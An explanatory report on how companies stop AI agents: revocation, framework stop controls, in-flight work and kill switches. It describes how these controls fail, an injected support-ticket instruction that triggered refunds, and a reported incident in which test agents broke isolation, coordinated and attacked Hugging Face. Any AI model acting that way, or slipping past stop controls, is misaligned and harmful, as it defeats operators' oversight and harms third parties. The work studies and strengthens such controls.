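A large company may have many gateways, each with a saved copy of what the agents are allowed to do. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the progress of a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
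5. Every gateway enforces it.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

They argue that nobody should call a revocation complete without evidence from the last two stages. Without that evidence, a revocation that has worked everywhere can look the same as one that has failed at half the gateways.

To demonstrate this, they set up eight gateways and two receivers, each passing revocations to four of the gateways. They then cut one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways never received it, and 112 of 225 calls took effect. Exactly 112 calls went to those four gateways, so the proportion reflects the test's design and doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice.

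Another test used an agent that chose its own actions on ten file and database tasks. The gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls when the revocation reached them. When the revocation reached the receiver but not the gateways, they allowed 344 calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases. The agent kept working because nothing refused its calls, not because it had evaded a control.

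The clerk's stop page shouldn't display "stopped" when the bank acknowledges the request. It could list the gateways that have confirmed they are refusing the token, and show the bank's record of payments for the next few minutes. This would still miss any gateway the company had left off its list. It also wouldn't recall the payment queued for 16:00, because, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns, a service may no longer check the token for work it has already accepted.

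### What short lifetimes cost

Short-lived tokens limit the damage well, but an agent that uses them soon stops working if the issuer fails. This is the main reason to issue long-lived tokens instead.

The table compares three token lifetimes for an agent that makes two calls a second. It assumes that agents renew tokens only when they expire, that renewals are spread evenly over time, and that the payment service checks signed tokens without contacting the issuer.

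| Token lifetime | Most calls after revocation | Renewals per agent per hour | Average working time lost in a 10-minute issuer outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7,200 | 1 | 50 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 12 | 7 minutes 30 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 60 | 120 | 9 minutes 45 seconds |

Five in six agents would get through the outage unaffected with 60-minute tokens, while all of them would stop within half a minute with 30-second tokens. Shortening the token lifetime from 60 minutes to five removes most of the extra calls but also causes most of the lost time, so going down to 30 seconds adds relatively little disruption if the company can handle the renewals.

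Asking the issuer about every call has a similar weakness, because the service gets no answers during an outage. Deochake says this kind of check fails open, meaning that services allow requests when they can't reach the issuer. But that is the service's choice, and a bank can refuse payments instead. Heartbeats depend on the parent instead of the issuer, so at the recommended settings a 40-second interruption freezes every legitimate agent below the parent. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work and suggests sending heartbeats by two routes or allowing a grace period, though a grace period would also let an agent keep its access for longer after a stop.

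*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that if agents ask for permission too often, users tire of it and grant broad approvals that the system saves. Routine credential renewals should therefore be automatic, with a person involved only when the agent requests something unusual or risky.

A company can give an agent credentials with different lifetimes for different tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends issuing a separate credential at the start of each task and making it last no longer than necessary. The invoice agent could have a one-hour token for reading invoices and a separate 30-second token for each batch of payments. If the issuer failed, the agent could still read invoices and prepare payments.

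## Do the stop controls built into agent frameworks hold back actions?

A company can build its harness on a framework, a library of ready-made code for running agents. Frameworks usually include controls that pause a run until a person approves an action, cancel a run, or end one that takes too long. These stops are the easiest to use, because the clerk can click Reject or Cancel without involving the bank or the network team.

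In *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint, Khan tested the stop controls in six open-source agent frameworks. Each framework let through at least one action that an operator would expect it to stop.

### Four promises, tested without a model

Khan starts from what an operator would assume on seeing controls with names like "approve" and "cancel":

- While a run is waiting for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
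- An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
- Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- Once the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

The frameworks' makers don't state these promises explicitly, and Khan leaves it to them to say which gaps are bugs and which are deliberate. But anyone who sets up "ask me before issuing a refund" expects the framework to hold the refund until they approve it.

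To test the promises, Khan replaced the model with a script that always requests the same tool calls. The tools only added an entry to a log and didn't pay or email anyone. Khan paused, rejected, cancelled or timed out each run and checked the log for entries that shouldn't have been there. Because the script never varies, any failure comes from the framework and not from changes in a model's output. The results were the same in at least three computing environments.

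| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats on resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
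| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes, for some tools | Yes, but it reports the timeout only afterwards |

CrewAI collects human feedback after a tool has run, so Khan left it out of the approval counts. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework have no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.

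### How a payment gets past a pause

Suppose the invoice company built its harness on LangGraph before the forged invoice arrived. Its developer knew that fraudsters often send new account numbers, so the harness prompts the clerk before changing a supplier's bank details.

1. The model's reply contains two tool calls. One changes the supplier's account number, and the other pays the invoice to the new number.
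2. LangGraph starts both calls as parallel branches of a single step.
3. The branch that changes the account number reaches the approval and pauses.
4. The payment branch has no approval of its own, so it sends the payment.
5. The step ends, and the approval request appears on the clerk's screen.
6. The clerk clicks Reject, but the bank already has the payment.

The payment went out before the approval request appeared, so a faster clerk couldn't have prevented it. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Changing the length of the pause made no difference.

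Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, each with one approval. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval, but on a parallel branch, took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch.

So an approval in LangGraph holds back the actions that wait for it, but not those running in parallel. The developer could have stopped the forged payment by requiring approval directly before the payment tool runs. That is worth doing, but it relies on the developer remembering every tool that can do harm, including tools added later.

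These results have some independent support. On the framework's user forum, a reply to MSJavaScript in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow* describes a test on version 1.2.9, newer than the version Khan used for his live runs. When one branch paused, a parallel branch already due to run in that step still ran, but its next step waited.

Another reply, to a user called gui in *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, explains why. LangGraph cancels the other branches when one fails with an error, but it doesn't count an approval pause as an error. A developer who wants a failed safety check to halt an agent running in parallel therefore has to make the check raise an error. Even then, the agent stops only after the check finishes, and anything it did in the meantime isn't undone. Neither reply gives its writer's affiliation.

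Khan argues that this is a problem for any framework that runs branches in parallel and pauses only the branch that needs approval. Either the other branches' actions wait too, which slows the agent, or some of them run during the pause. The only way to avoid both is to require permission for each action from a component that the step's own schedule doesn't control. A framework could include such a component, but none of the five with approvals did.

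### Actions that repeat or arrive late

LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns in its documentation that a node (the code for one part of a workflow) restarts from the beginning when a run resumes. Suppose a node in the invoice agent pays a small invoice and then asks the clerk to approve a large one. When the clerk approves, the node starts again and pays the small invoice a second time.

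A reply in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* says the restart is intentional and that a node's code has no supported way to detect it. Developers can put the action in a separate node after the approval, or attach a key that lets the recipient recognise a repeat. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoided the problem in Khan's tests because they save the results of finished work, so pausing doesn't have to cause repetition.

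Cancellation failed in some form in all six frameworks. In the five Python ones, it failed because tools run on a separate thread, a part of the program that the framework can't interrupt. The framework reports that it has cancelled the run, but the thread keeps going and completes the action. Joshi found the same fault when Ctrl-C appeared to abort a command that in fact finished.

Tools written in an interruptible style stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. They didn't stop cleanly in LangGraph.js, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt such code from outside. Whether Cancel works can therefore depend on the programming language and how the tool is written, neither of which the clerk can see.

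Resuming a cancelled run can repeat an action. A reply to CxyZyr in *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution* warns that LangGraph saves progress only between steps, so a node cancelled midway will run again when the run resumes. If a payment went out after the cancellation, resuming the run could send another.

Timeouts fail in much the same way. The OpenAI framework sensibly rejects the configuration when a developer puts a time limit on a tool that the framework couldn't interrupt, so the developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

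Khan considers late actions less serious than the pause leak, since they involve only the action under way. I'm less sure about that ranking for a kill switch. People usually press Cancel because of the action under way, and in the clerk's case that could be the forged payment.

More robust software solves only some of these problems. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long jobs that have to survive crashes. It prevented repeated actions, but a parallel action still ran during a wait for approval, and timed-out work still took effect. Cancelled work did too, unless the tool regularly checked in with the engine. Temporal's makers document this behaviour for cancellations and timeouts, so developers who read the manual will know to expect it.

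### How often would a real agent trigger the leak?

The leak can occur only when a model requests a consequential action in the same reply as another call. Khan measured how often models do this on ten tasks he had written, with 100 runs of each. GPT-4o did it in 14% of its usable runs, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek V4-flash in none.

These averages combine very different results across tasks. GPT-4o produced the risky combination in 75% of runs on a clean-up task but never on a transfer task, while Claude produced it in 34% of runs on the transfer task but never on the clean-up task. Results also depended on how the model was accessed. Llama scored almost zero when Khan reached it through a shared service, and he could have mistaken this for caution if he hadn't tried another provider.

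Khan then ran four models on LangGraph, using the three tasks that most often produced the leak. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama for 56, Claude for 26 and DeepSeek for none. The leak occurred in every run where the model produced the risky plan. GPT-4o had similar leak rates on LlamaIndex (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

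The 215 leaks occurred in a test workflow where Khan had put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the other, so a risky plan was bound to leak, as he more or less acknowledges. His random workflows suggest that the action would have waited if the approval had been directly in front of it. The live runs show that real models can trigger the fault in a badly wired harness, but not how often approvals fail in companies.

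On more natural tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. Across 431 turns with tool calls, the models tended to look things up in parallel and then act in sequence. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more changes in one reply in 9 of its 52 replies with consequential actions, and Claude never did.

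That habit seems to depend on the task. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and the model requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. An invoice agent that pays a supplier and emails a confirmation does this kind of job. A newer model may behave differently.

An attacker can also trigger the risky plan. Khan hid an instruction in a customer's support ticket telling the agent to issue a refund. GPT-4o produced the risky plan in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. All 121 refunds went out during the approval pause. So a low rate of risky plans on ordinary work is little reassurance for an agent that reads invoices from strangers.

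To see whether users had encountered these failures, Khan searched the frameworks' public bug reports and found 13 incidents, from LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated actions, five involved parallel approvals, and two involved work that continued after a cancellation. None of the five reports on parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while somebody was still deciding. Users may not have noticed such actions, but for now the evidence from ordinary use is better for repeated and late actions than for the pause leak.

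### SoundGate

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a gate that runs as a separate program. Just before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action (such as "pay invoice 1043") and whether the action needs approval. The tool goes ahead only if SoundGate releases the action. SoundGate applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
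2. If this run has already had the same action released, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework still starts both of the invoice agent's calls at once. But if the company has marked payments as needing approval, SoundGate holds the payment while the clerk looks at the new account number. Lookups don't go through SoundGate, so the rest of the agent's work continues. If the clerk cancels the run and a leftover thread tries to pay a minute later, SoundGate blocks the payment.

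With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, nor did any of the 400 runs with the hidden refund instruction. SoundGate also stopped the failures that Khan had found in each of the six frameworks.

If the harness creates a new key whenever a node restarts, SoundGate will treat a repeated payment as new and release it. If two invoices share a key within a run, it will refuse the second payment. A key based on the invoice number avoids both problems. Some payments have two stages, in which the bank first reserves the money and then takes it, and each stage needs its own key. Rejecting the second stage leaves the money reserved, and SoundGate can't take back anything it has already released.

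SoundGate is fail-closed. A held action can wait forever if nobody answers, but a company can add a small program that rejects it after a deadline. An optional signature check on each decision stops an agent from approving its own payments, as long as the agent can't read the signing key.

SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench, it added about 1.1 milliseconds to a typical write and 3.3 at most, and it released all 20 writes. Task success differed from the runs without a gate in eight episodes. Three of those differences favoured the gate, which suggests that most were due to chance, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out a small effect. A more durable mode saves each decision to disk before replying, so a crash can't erase a cancellation. On Khan's workstation this typically took 7 to 11 milliseconds, still far less than a model needs to write a reply.

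### What the proofs cover

Khan checked SoundGate's rules with several formal verification tools, which cover every case within a mathematical description of a program instead of trying examples. The checks showed that the rules never release a rejected action, a held action before a decision, the same action twice, or anything from a run that has been cancelled. One tool searched about 75 million possible states, and another proved the rules sound for any number of runs.

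These proofs apply to a model of the rules, not to the program itself. To check that the program matches the model, Khan ran both on the same 12 million random operations, and their results never differed. Another tool checked the actual program for errors when two requests arrive at the same moment. The work uncovered two bugs, one of which could have released an action twice. Together, the proofs and checks are good evidence that SoundGate makes the right decision about the requests it receives.

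It doesn't show that every tool sends a request. SoundGate depends on complete mediation, so a developer who forgets to connect one tool leaves a way around it. The connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, but someone still has to find every tool that can act on the outside world.

With Khan's network controls in place, a tool can connect only to SoundGate, so one that someone forgot to route through it fails visibly the first time it runs. A further restriction blocked the local routes he tried, including writing to a file. These methods work on Linux, and he didn't test equivalents on other systems. The tool presumably can't reach the bank either, so the company would need something beyond SoundGate to send approved payments, such as the gateway that holds the bank token.

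### What the maintainers have done

No maintainer of the six frameworks appears to have replied to the study publicly, but some repairs were already under way. Khan reports that LangGraph's maintainers have logged the lack of a proper barrier when several approvals are pending, and that the issue was still open as a possible enhancement. They had adopted a partial fix for single approvals, and in January 2026 they closed three bugs in how parallel approvals are matched to their answers.

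Khan himself reported another LangGraph fault, in which a crash during saving can make an action run twice. Several other developers reproduced it, and contributors have proposed fixes.

Maintainers may not want every pause to hold back everything, because some users need the rest of a workflow to keep running while one part waits. MSJavaScript, for example, asked how to do this during a long calculation. A framework could offer both a strict pause for approvals and a looser one for slow jobs, provided their names distinguish them clearly.

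Khan worked alone and built both the tests and the product that passes them. His code is open to inspection, but a full independent replication would add a lot of evidence. The results also apply only to the versions he tested. He left out closed, hosted agent platforms because outsiders can't examine how they run, and a provider's Cancel button could have the same faults. A customer can test the button in a test account by starting a slow tool call, cancelling the run and checking whether the action still happens.

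## How can work already handed on be stopped?

The clerk can cancel the invoice agent's task, end its harness and have its token revoked at 14:10, but even if all three stops work, the queued payment will still go out at 16:00.

That payment is in-flight work, meaning work the agent has handed on that can still take effect after the agent halts. Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang describe a similar case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its operator then receives a successful reply to a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the process exit. All three observations are accurate, but none covers the queue, where a worker on another machine can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

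Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep an agent's authority in effect without the agent. The invoice agent already has the first two carriers in this table and could easily acquire the others.

| Carrier | At the invoice company | Why halting the agent doesn't end it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue entry | The payment due for release at 16:00 | The bank already has the instruction | The bank deletes it, or checks the authority again before release |
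| Timer | The 02:00 run | A separate service starts it | Somebody disables the schedule, and the issuer refuses the run a token |
| Webhook (a web address that another service calls when something happens) | A supplier's website calls the company about each new invoice, which starts a run | The call comes from outside | Somebody deletes the registration, and the company rejects late calls |
| Reservation | The bank has set money aside for a supplier to collect by Friday | The bank holds the reservation | The bank releases the money and refuses to let the supplier collect it |
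| Delegated task | Another firm's agent is settling a disputed bill | It runs on that firm's machines | The firm proves the task has ended, or every service it could use refuses it |

### What "cancelled" means in MCP and A2A

Agents often hand work on through one of two protocols, MCP or A2A. Both let the sender request cancellation, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) makes support for cancelling ordinary tool calls optional. To cancel a call, the harness sends a notice that identifies the request or, in some set-ups, closes the connection. The server should then stop work and send no reply, so the harness gets no confirmation that the cancellation succeeded. The server may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The harness should disregard any reply that arrives late,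 including one sent because the cancellation failed.

A separate Model Context Protocol extension, *Tasks*, covers longer jobs. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task it recognises, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status may still be "working" afterwards, and may end up as "completed". The harness may delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the request.

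Deleting that record is a bad idea in an emergency. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the command for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts both protocols. A stop program can now look up a task only if it has the task's ID, so the company should keep a copy of every ID outside the harness.

A2A, short for Agent2Agent, lets one agent delegate a task to another, often at a different company. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the delegating agent can't see the other's tools, memory, model or plans, only a description of the other agent, the task's ID and the states the task passes through. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the receiving server to attempt a cancellation but does not guarantee success, since the task may, for example, have reached a stage where the server can't cancel it.

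Google Cloud's reference page for the A2A cancel command says that if a service supports cancelling, callers should expect no more updates on the task. The end of updates doesn't mean all work has stopped, because the remote agent may have passed part of the job to a third agent before the cancellation arrived.

Webhooks can also trigger actions after a stop. An A2A agent can report progress by calling an address that the customer has registered, and the registration lasts until the task completes or somebody deletes it. If the invoice company has set up calls to that address to start a payment run, a late report from a task it tried to cancel could start one. The program that receives these calls should therefore check whether a stop is in force before acting on them.

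The protocols' designers have good reason to promise so little, because no server can recall an email that somebody has already read. In the task manager of Anduril, a US defence company, a task that no agent has received yet is cancelled at once. After an agent has received the task, that agent decides whether cancelling is possible, so the stop is in-band.

### Retiring the authority behind the work

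Someone trying to stop each carrier of the work separately would probably miss one. Zhu and Wang instead withdraw the authority on which all the work depends, then check that no service will act on that authority again. The end state is quiescence, in which the withdrawn authority can no longer cause any new effect. Work that relies on other authority can continue.

Suppose the company numbers each grant of authority to the invoice agent, and the current one is number 7. The method then has five steps:

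1. **Retire the authority.** The control plane records that number 7 has ended. At the same moment it fixes a list of the services it has to check and the messages that services have sent each other under number 7.
2. **Bar new grants.** From then on, the issuer refuses to create, delegate, reactivate or enlarge any permission under number 7. Number 8 comes into use only if somebody separately grants it.
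3. **Place a barrier at every service that can produce an effect.** The bank, the mail server and the supplier's website each start rejecting requests made under number 7.
4. **Account for each message between services.** Every message on the list must have exactly one recorded ending. Either a service on the list accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that something enforces.
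5. **Combine the signed reports.** Each service signs a report of what it found. A separate checker compares the reports and issues a certificate only if they are complete and consistent.

The second step deals with the 02:00 run, provided the run's authority comes from number 7. The scheduling service would start the run as usual, but the issuer would refuse it a token. If the finance department gave the scheduling service a standing permission of its own, the company has to retire that permission too.

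The order takes time to reach each service, so there is a delay between the first step and the third. Say the company retires number 7 at 14:10:00 and the bank's barrier goes up four seconds later. If the bank accepts a payment at 14:10:02, that payment still goes through. The bank has to issue a signed receipt showing that it accepted the payment before its barrier went up, and the payment then appears in the final report. Each service uses its own log to decide whether the payment or the barrier came first, so the bank's clock doesn't have to match the company's.

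The barriers have to check each request when it would take effect, since some agents may be out of contact when the company retires the authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, by the same two researchers, gives the example of an agent that is offline when somebody revokes its ancestor's authority and later comes back and presents a saved permission. A barrier can still refuse that agent, even though no stop message could have reached it while it was offline.

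Restoring a backup can cause the same problem. If the IT department reinstalls Monday's copy of the invoice agent, it may come with Monday's permissions. The two researchers propose treating a restored copy as a new agent, which needs a fresh decision about what it may do and doesn't get back any budget the old one had spent.

### Two empty queues and a message between them

The fourth step is necessary because two true reports can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the company's payment gateway forwards instructions to the bank over a slow connection. The gateway sends its last payment and correctly reports that it has nothing left to send. The bank correctly reports that it has nothing waiting, because the payment hasn't arrived yet. Together, the reports suggest that no payments are outstanding, but the last one is still in transit and reaches the bank a moment later.

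A barrier at the bank would reject that payment on arrival, but reports that the gateway's queue and the bank's queue are empty can't replace the barrier. Zhu and Wang prove the general point by comparing a situation in which the bank has already rejected the payment with one in which the payment is still on its way. Both queues are empty in each case, so nobody can tell the two situations apart without tracking the payment itself.

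Computer scientists met this problem in termination detection, the task of deciding whether a calculation spread over many machines has finished. All the machines can be idle while a message that will set one of them working again is still travelling.

In 1980, Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a way to detect when a calculation spread across several machines has finished. Each machine acknowledges every message it receives. If a message causes a machine to start work, the machine delays acknowledging that message until it is idle again and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. The calculation is therefore over when the machine that began it is idle and has received all its acknowledgements.

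Friedemann Mattern's 1987 paper on the subject includes methods that count messages instead. A single count isn't enough, because the totals can match while a message is still travelling. Suppose the gateway has sent five messages when the checker looks at its total. It then sends a sixth, which overtakes the third. By the time the checker looks at the bank's total, the bank has also received five messages, all except the third. One remedy is to count again and accept the result only if all four totals agree. Here the second count would show that the gateway had sent six.

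Zhu and Wang give every message its own ID, so the checker could detect that the third message was missing even when the totals matched. The control plane also fixes the list of messages when it retires the authority, so a later message can't be counted in place of a missing one.

Their question differs from the older one because it can't be settled by checking whether agents are still working. Payroll's agents can keep working after the invoice agent's authority has reached quiescence, so activity doesn't prove that the stop has failed. Inactivity doesn't prove that it has worked either, because every machine in the company could be idle at 01:59 with the night run due to start at 02:00.

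### Three verdicts

The checker can return one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service on the list has reported, every barrier is up, and every message and carrier is accounted for.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows that something is still live, such as an open task, a message with no recorded ending, or a payment that the bank accepted after its barrier went up.
- **Indeterminate:** the evidence shows no live work, but some of it is missing, out of date or contradictory.

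A known problem takes precedence over a missing report. If the bank shows a payment that got past its barrier, the verdict is "not quiescent" even if the mail server hasn't replied, because the server's reply couldn't change that verdict.

The third verdict prevents silence from being counted as success. If the provider of the rented container doesn't answer for 30 minutes, the container may have lost its connection and stopped, or the payment sub-agent may still be working inside it. The clerk can't tell which from the silence, even after an hour. Zhu and Wang also rule out several other shortcuts, including taking a majority vote among the services and accepting the agent's own word that it has stopped.

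Software often stops waiting for a request that has timed out, and the Model Context Protocol advises a harness to cancel the request and do the same. This keeps the harness from hanging, but a stop page that treated a timeout as proof that the work had stopped would report success when the company had the least evidence of it.

A service enforces a token's expiry time whether or not anybody has heard from the agent. Zhu and Wang therefore accept expiry as evidence, as long as the clock is reliable and somebody has accounted for the work started with the token.

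The drawback of this caution is that one service that never comes back can prevent the certificate from ever being issued, although the barriers at the other services still work. If the verdict is "indeterminate", the clerk can telephone the provider or ask the bank to freeze the account that the container pays from. The stop page should name the missing service so that the clerk knows whom to call. If the verdict comes up in every drill because some minor service never reports, staff may learn to ignore it.

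### Keeping work that has another authority

The agent that checks bank account details also serves payroll, so revoking the invoice agent's authority shouldn't necessarily stop all of its checks. VERA (see the section on revocation) identifies which agents still have a valid source of authority. Zhu and Wang go further by recording which authority each job is using.

Suppose the account checker is halfway through a check for the invoice agent, and payroll's authority would also cover it. The job can continue under payroll only if the control plane makes a fresh decision under payroll's current authority, transfers the job in a single step and issues a single-use receipt. The job must stay the same and gain no wider powers. Any sub-agents working on it need their own receipts unless the same step covers them. Without these rules, somebody could keep the invoice agent's unfinished work running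 just by relabelling it as payroll's.

Some jobs need two authorities together. If a large payment requires approval from both the invoice department and the treasury, retiring the invoice department ends the job, even though the treasury's approval is still valid. The records therefore have to show whether two authorities are alternatives or both necessary. With only a plain list of an agent's authorities, the company would either stop payroll's work for no reason or let a half-approved payment through.

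### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran 17 test cases, all of which ended as they had specified. In the most informative cases, a worker program had scheduled an action before the controller intervened. The worker acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
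| Cancelled the task and retired the authority, but placed no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the authority and placed a barrier | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, and then restarted the system | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, while another process still had the old records in memory | 1 | Rejected |

The worker received and acknowledged a cancellation each time, so the difference must come from the barrier. The second row is the most useful for the invoice company. Retiring an authority at the centre stops new permissions from being issued, but it doesn't stop work that already has permission.

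The other cases tested the rest of the method. Two left out a barrier or a service's report, and both received the verdict "indeterminate". An open task and a message still in transit each led to a verdict of "not quiescent". One job moved successfully to an alternative authority, while another that needed two authorities failed when it presented only one. A second, independently written program checked the records and confirmed all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered and resealed to look genuine.

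These tests are small, with one or two cases for each situation, and the same researchers wrote the method, the cases and both programs. The test actions were harmless entries in a local file, and no real bank, MCP server or cloud provider took part. The results show that the logic works as designed on one machine. The difficult part will be getting outside companies to install barriers and sign reports.

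Zhu and Wang's broader claim rests on a proof that the checker never certifies quiescence falsely. Like Khan's guarantees for his gate, the proof assumes complete mediation, in this case at every service that can produce an effect. It also assumes that the list of services is complete and that their reports are truthful. If the company forgets to list a supplier's website where the agent has a login, the checker will certify quiescence without querying that site.

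### What nobody can certify or undo

A service can't take part if it offers no way to query its work, no barrier, no expiry time and no receipt when a task ends. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can reliably certify such a service from outside. If it looks the same whether or not a delayed job is waiting, any checker that approves it when nothing is waiting will also wrongly approve it when a job is. Better software doesn't help, because the evidence it needs doesn't exist.

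Another firm's agent can easily be such a service, since A2A doesn't reveal how an agent works and a cancellation may not succeed. The company can still block some of the agent's actions from outside. If the agent can pay a disputed bill only from the company's bank account, a barrier at the bank stops the payment whatever the agent does. But if the agent can also email the supplier from its own address and promise a refund, no barrier at the company or its bank will stop the promise. The company should find out which actions it can't block before delegating the task.

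A certificate of quiescence also doesn't undo anything. Zhu and Wang treat an effect as committed once it can proceed without another permission check. If the bank rechecks the company's authority before releasing a queued payment, its barrier will stop the one due at 16:00. If the bank checks only when it accepts the instruction, the payment was committed before the clerk noticed anything. The checker could then correctly certify quiescence at 14:20, with the payment listed among the receipts, and the money would still leave at 16:00.

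Somebody therefore has to read the list of committed effects and decide what to do about each. The bank may be able to delete the queued payment before 16:00, or try to recover the money afterwards. The invoice agent no longer has any authority, so a person or another agent needs separate permission to clean up, which the company should arrange in advance. Some effects, such as sending a supplier's bank details to a fraudster, can't be reversed.

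The company can reduce the problem by handing work on later. If its own gateway held each payment until the release time, the 16:00 payment would still be there at 14:10, and a barrier at the gateway would stop it. But a gateway failure at 16:00 would make the payment late.

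## Can a switch stop many agents, or agents run by someone else?

The clerk had to deal with one invoice agent and two sub-agents. Suppose the company grows and now runs 100 agents, each in its own container with its own bank token. A stop that works 99 times in 100 on a single agent will usually miss at least one of the 100. And if an agent attacks the company from somebody else's machines, the company can keep it out but can't switch it off.

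### The arithmetic of 100 agents

Suppose each of 100 agents acts through one channel, and a stop closes each channel with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all 100 close is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so at least one agent keeps going in about 63% of stops. For the whole group to stop 99% of the time, each channel would have to close with probability 0.9999. An agent with a bank token, a mailbox and a background script has three channels, so it counts three times in this calculation.

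Real faults are often shared. Suppose all 100 containers get their stop order from one server, which is down 1% of the time, and nothing else fails. The probability that all 100 agents stop is then 0.99, compared with 0.37 for separate channels, but the other 1% of the time they all keep running. The average number still running is one either way. The shared server is better if a single surviving agent could do the worst of the damage, for example by leaking the customer list, while separate channels are better if staff can find and stop one or two survivors by hand but not 100.

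A backup is less useful if the same fault can disable both it and the main switch. If a gateway and a network cut-off each fail in 1% of shutdown attempts, both fail once in 10,000 attempts when their failures are independent, but once in 100 when the failures all come from an administrator login they share.

Delay also grows with numbers. If 100 agents each act once a second, a delay of two minutes allows 12,000 actions.

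Communication between agents creates another shared fault, because one agent can tell the others how to get round the switch. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a way round it, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent will. All 100 may soon know the method, whereas without communication the others would have to find it for themselves.

### Shared chokepoints

A company can stop many agents at once if they all depend on something it controls, such as one model endpoint or one gateway. Shutting that off halts every agent that needs it, including any the company forgot to list. Agents that use different models, hold their own tokens and connect directly to outside services have no single point where the company can stop them all.

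Closing a chokepoint also halts agents that were doing nothing wrong. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should list all their agents and divide them into smaller groups, each managed through the cloud platform's existing controls. With ten groups of ten, the invoice company could stop the payment agents and leave payroll running. To stop everything, it would have to close ten gates. If each gate works 99% of the time, all ten would work about 90% of the time.

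According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop a large group of its own agents, and Hugging Face had to stop the same agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards. It intended the agents to work in isolation from one another.

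*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read the agents' transcripts, mostly using AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's response was outside their remit, so the dates for OpenAI's actions come from its own technical report, published on the same day, 26 August.

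| When | Who acted | What they halted | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Nothing; on-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop | The whole test |
| 5 July | OpenAI | A compromised package store that the agents shared, and the agents' credentials | The test, which resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | The intruders' access to its network | The agents, on OpenAI's machines |
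| 19 July, from 17:37 UTC | OpenAI | The test's active runs | Accounts and containers that the agents had created |
| 20 July | OpenAI | New runs of the test, outbound network access for research containers, and the agents' accounts | Other work on the research model |
| 23 to 25 July | OpenAI | All known work on the research model's family, then training | One saved version of a related model |
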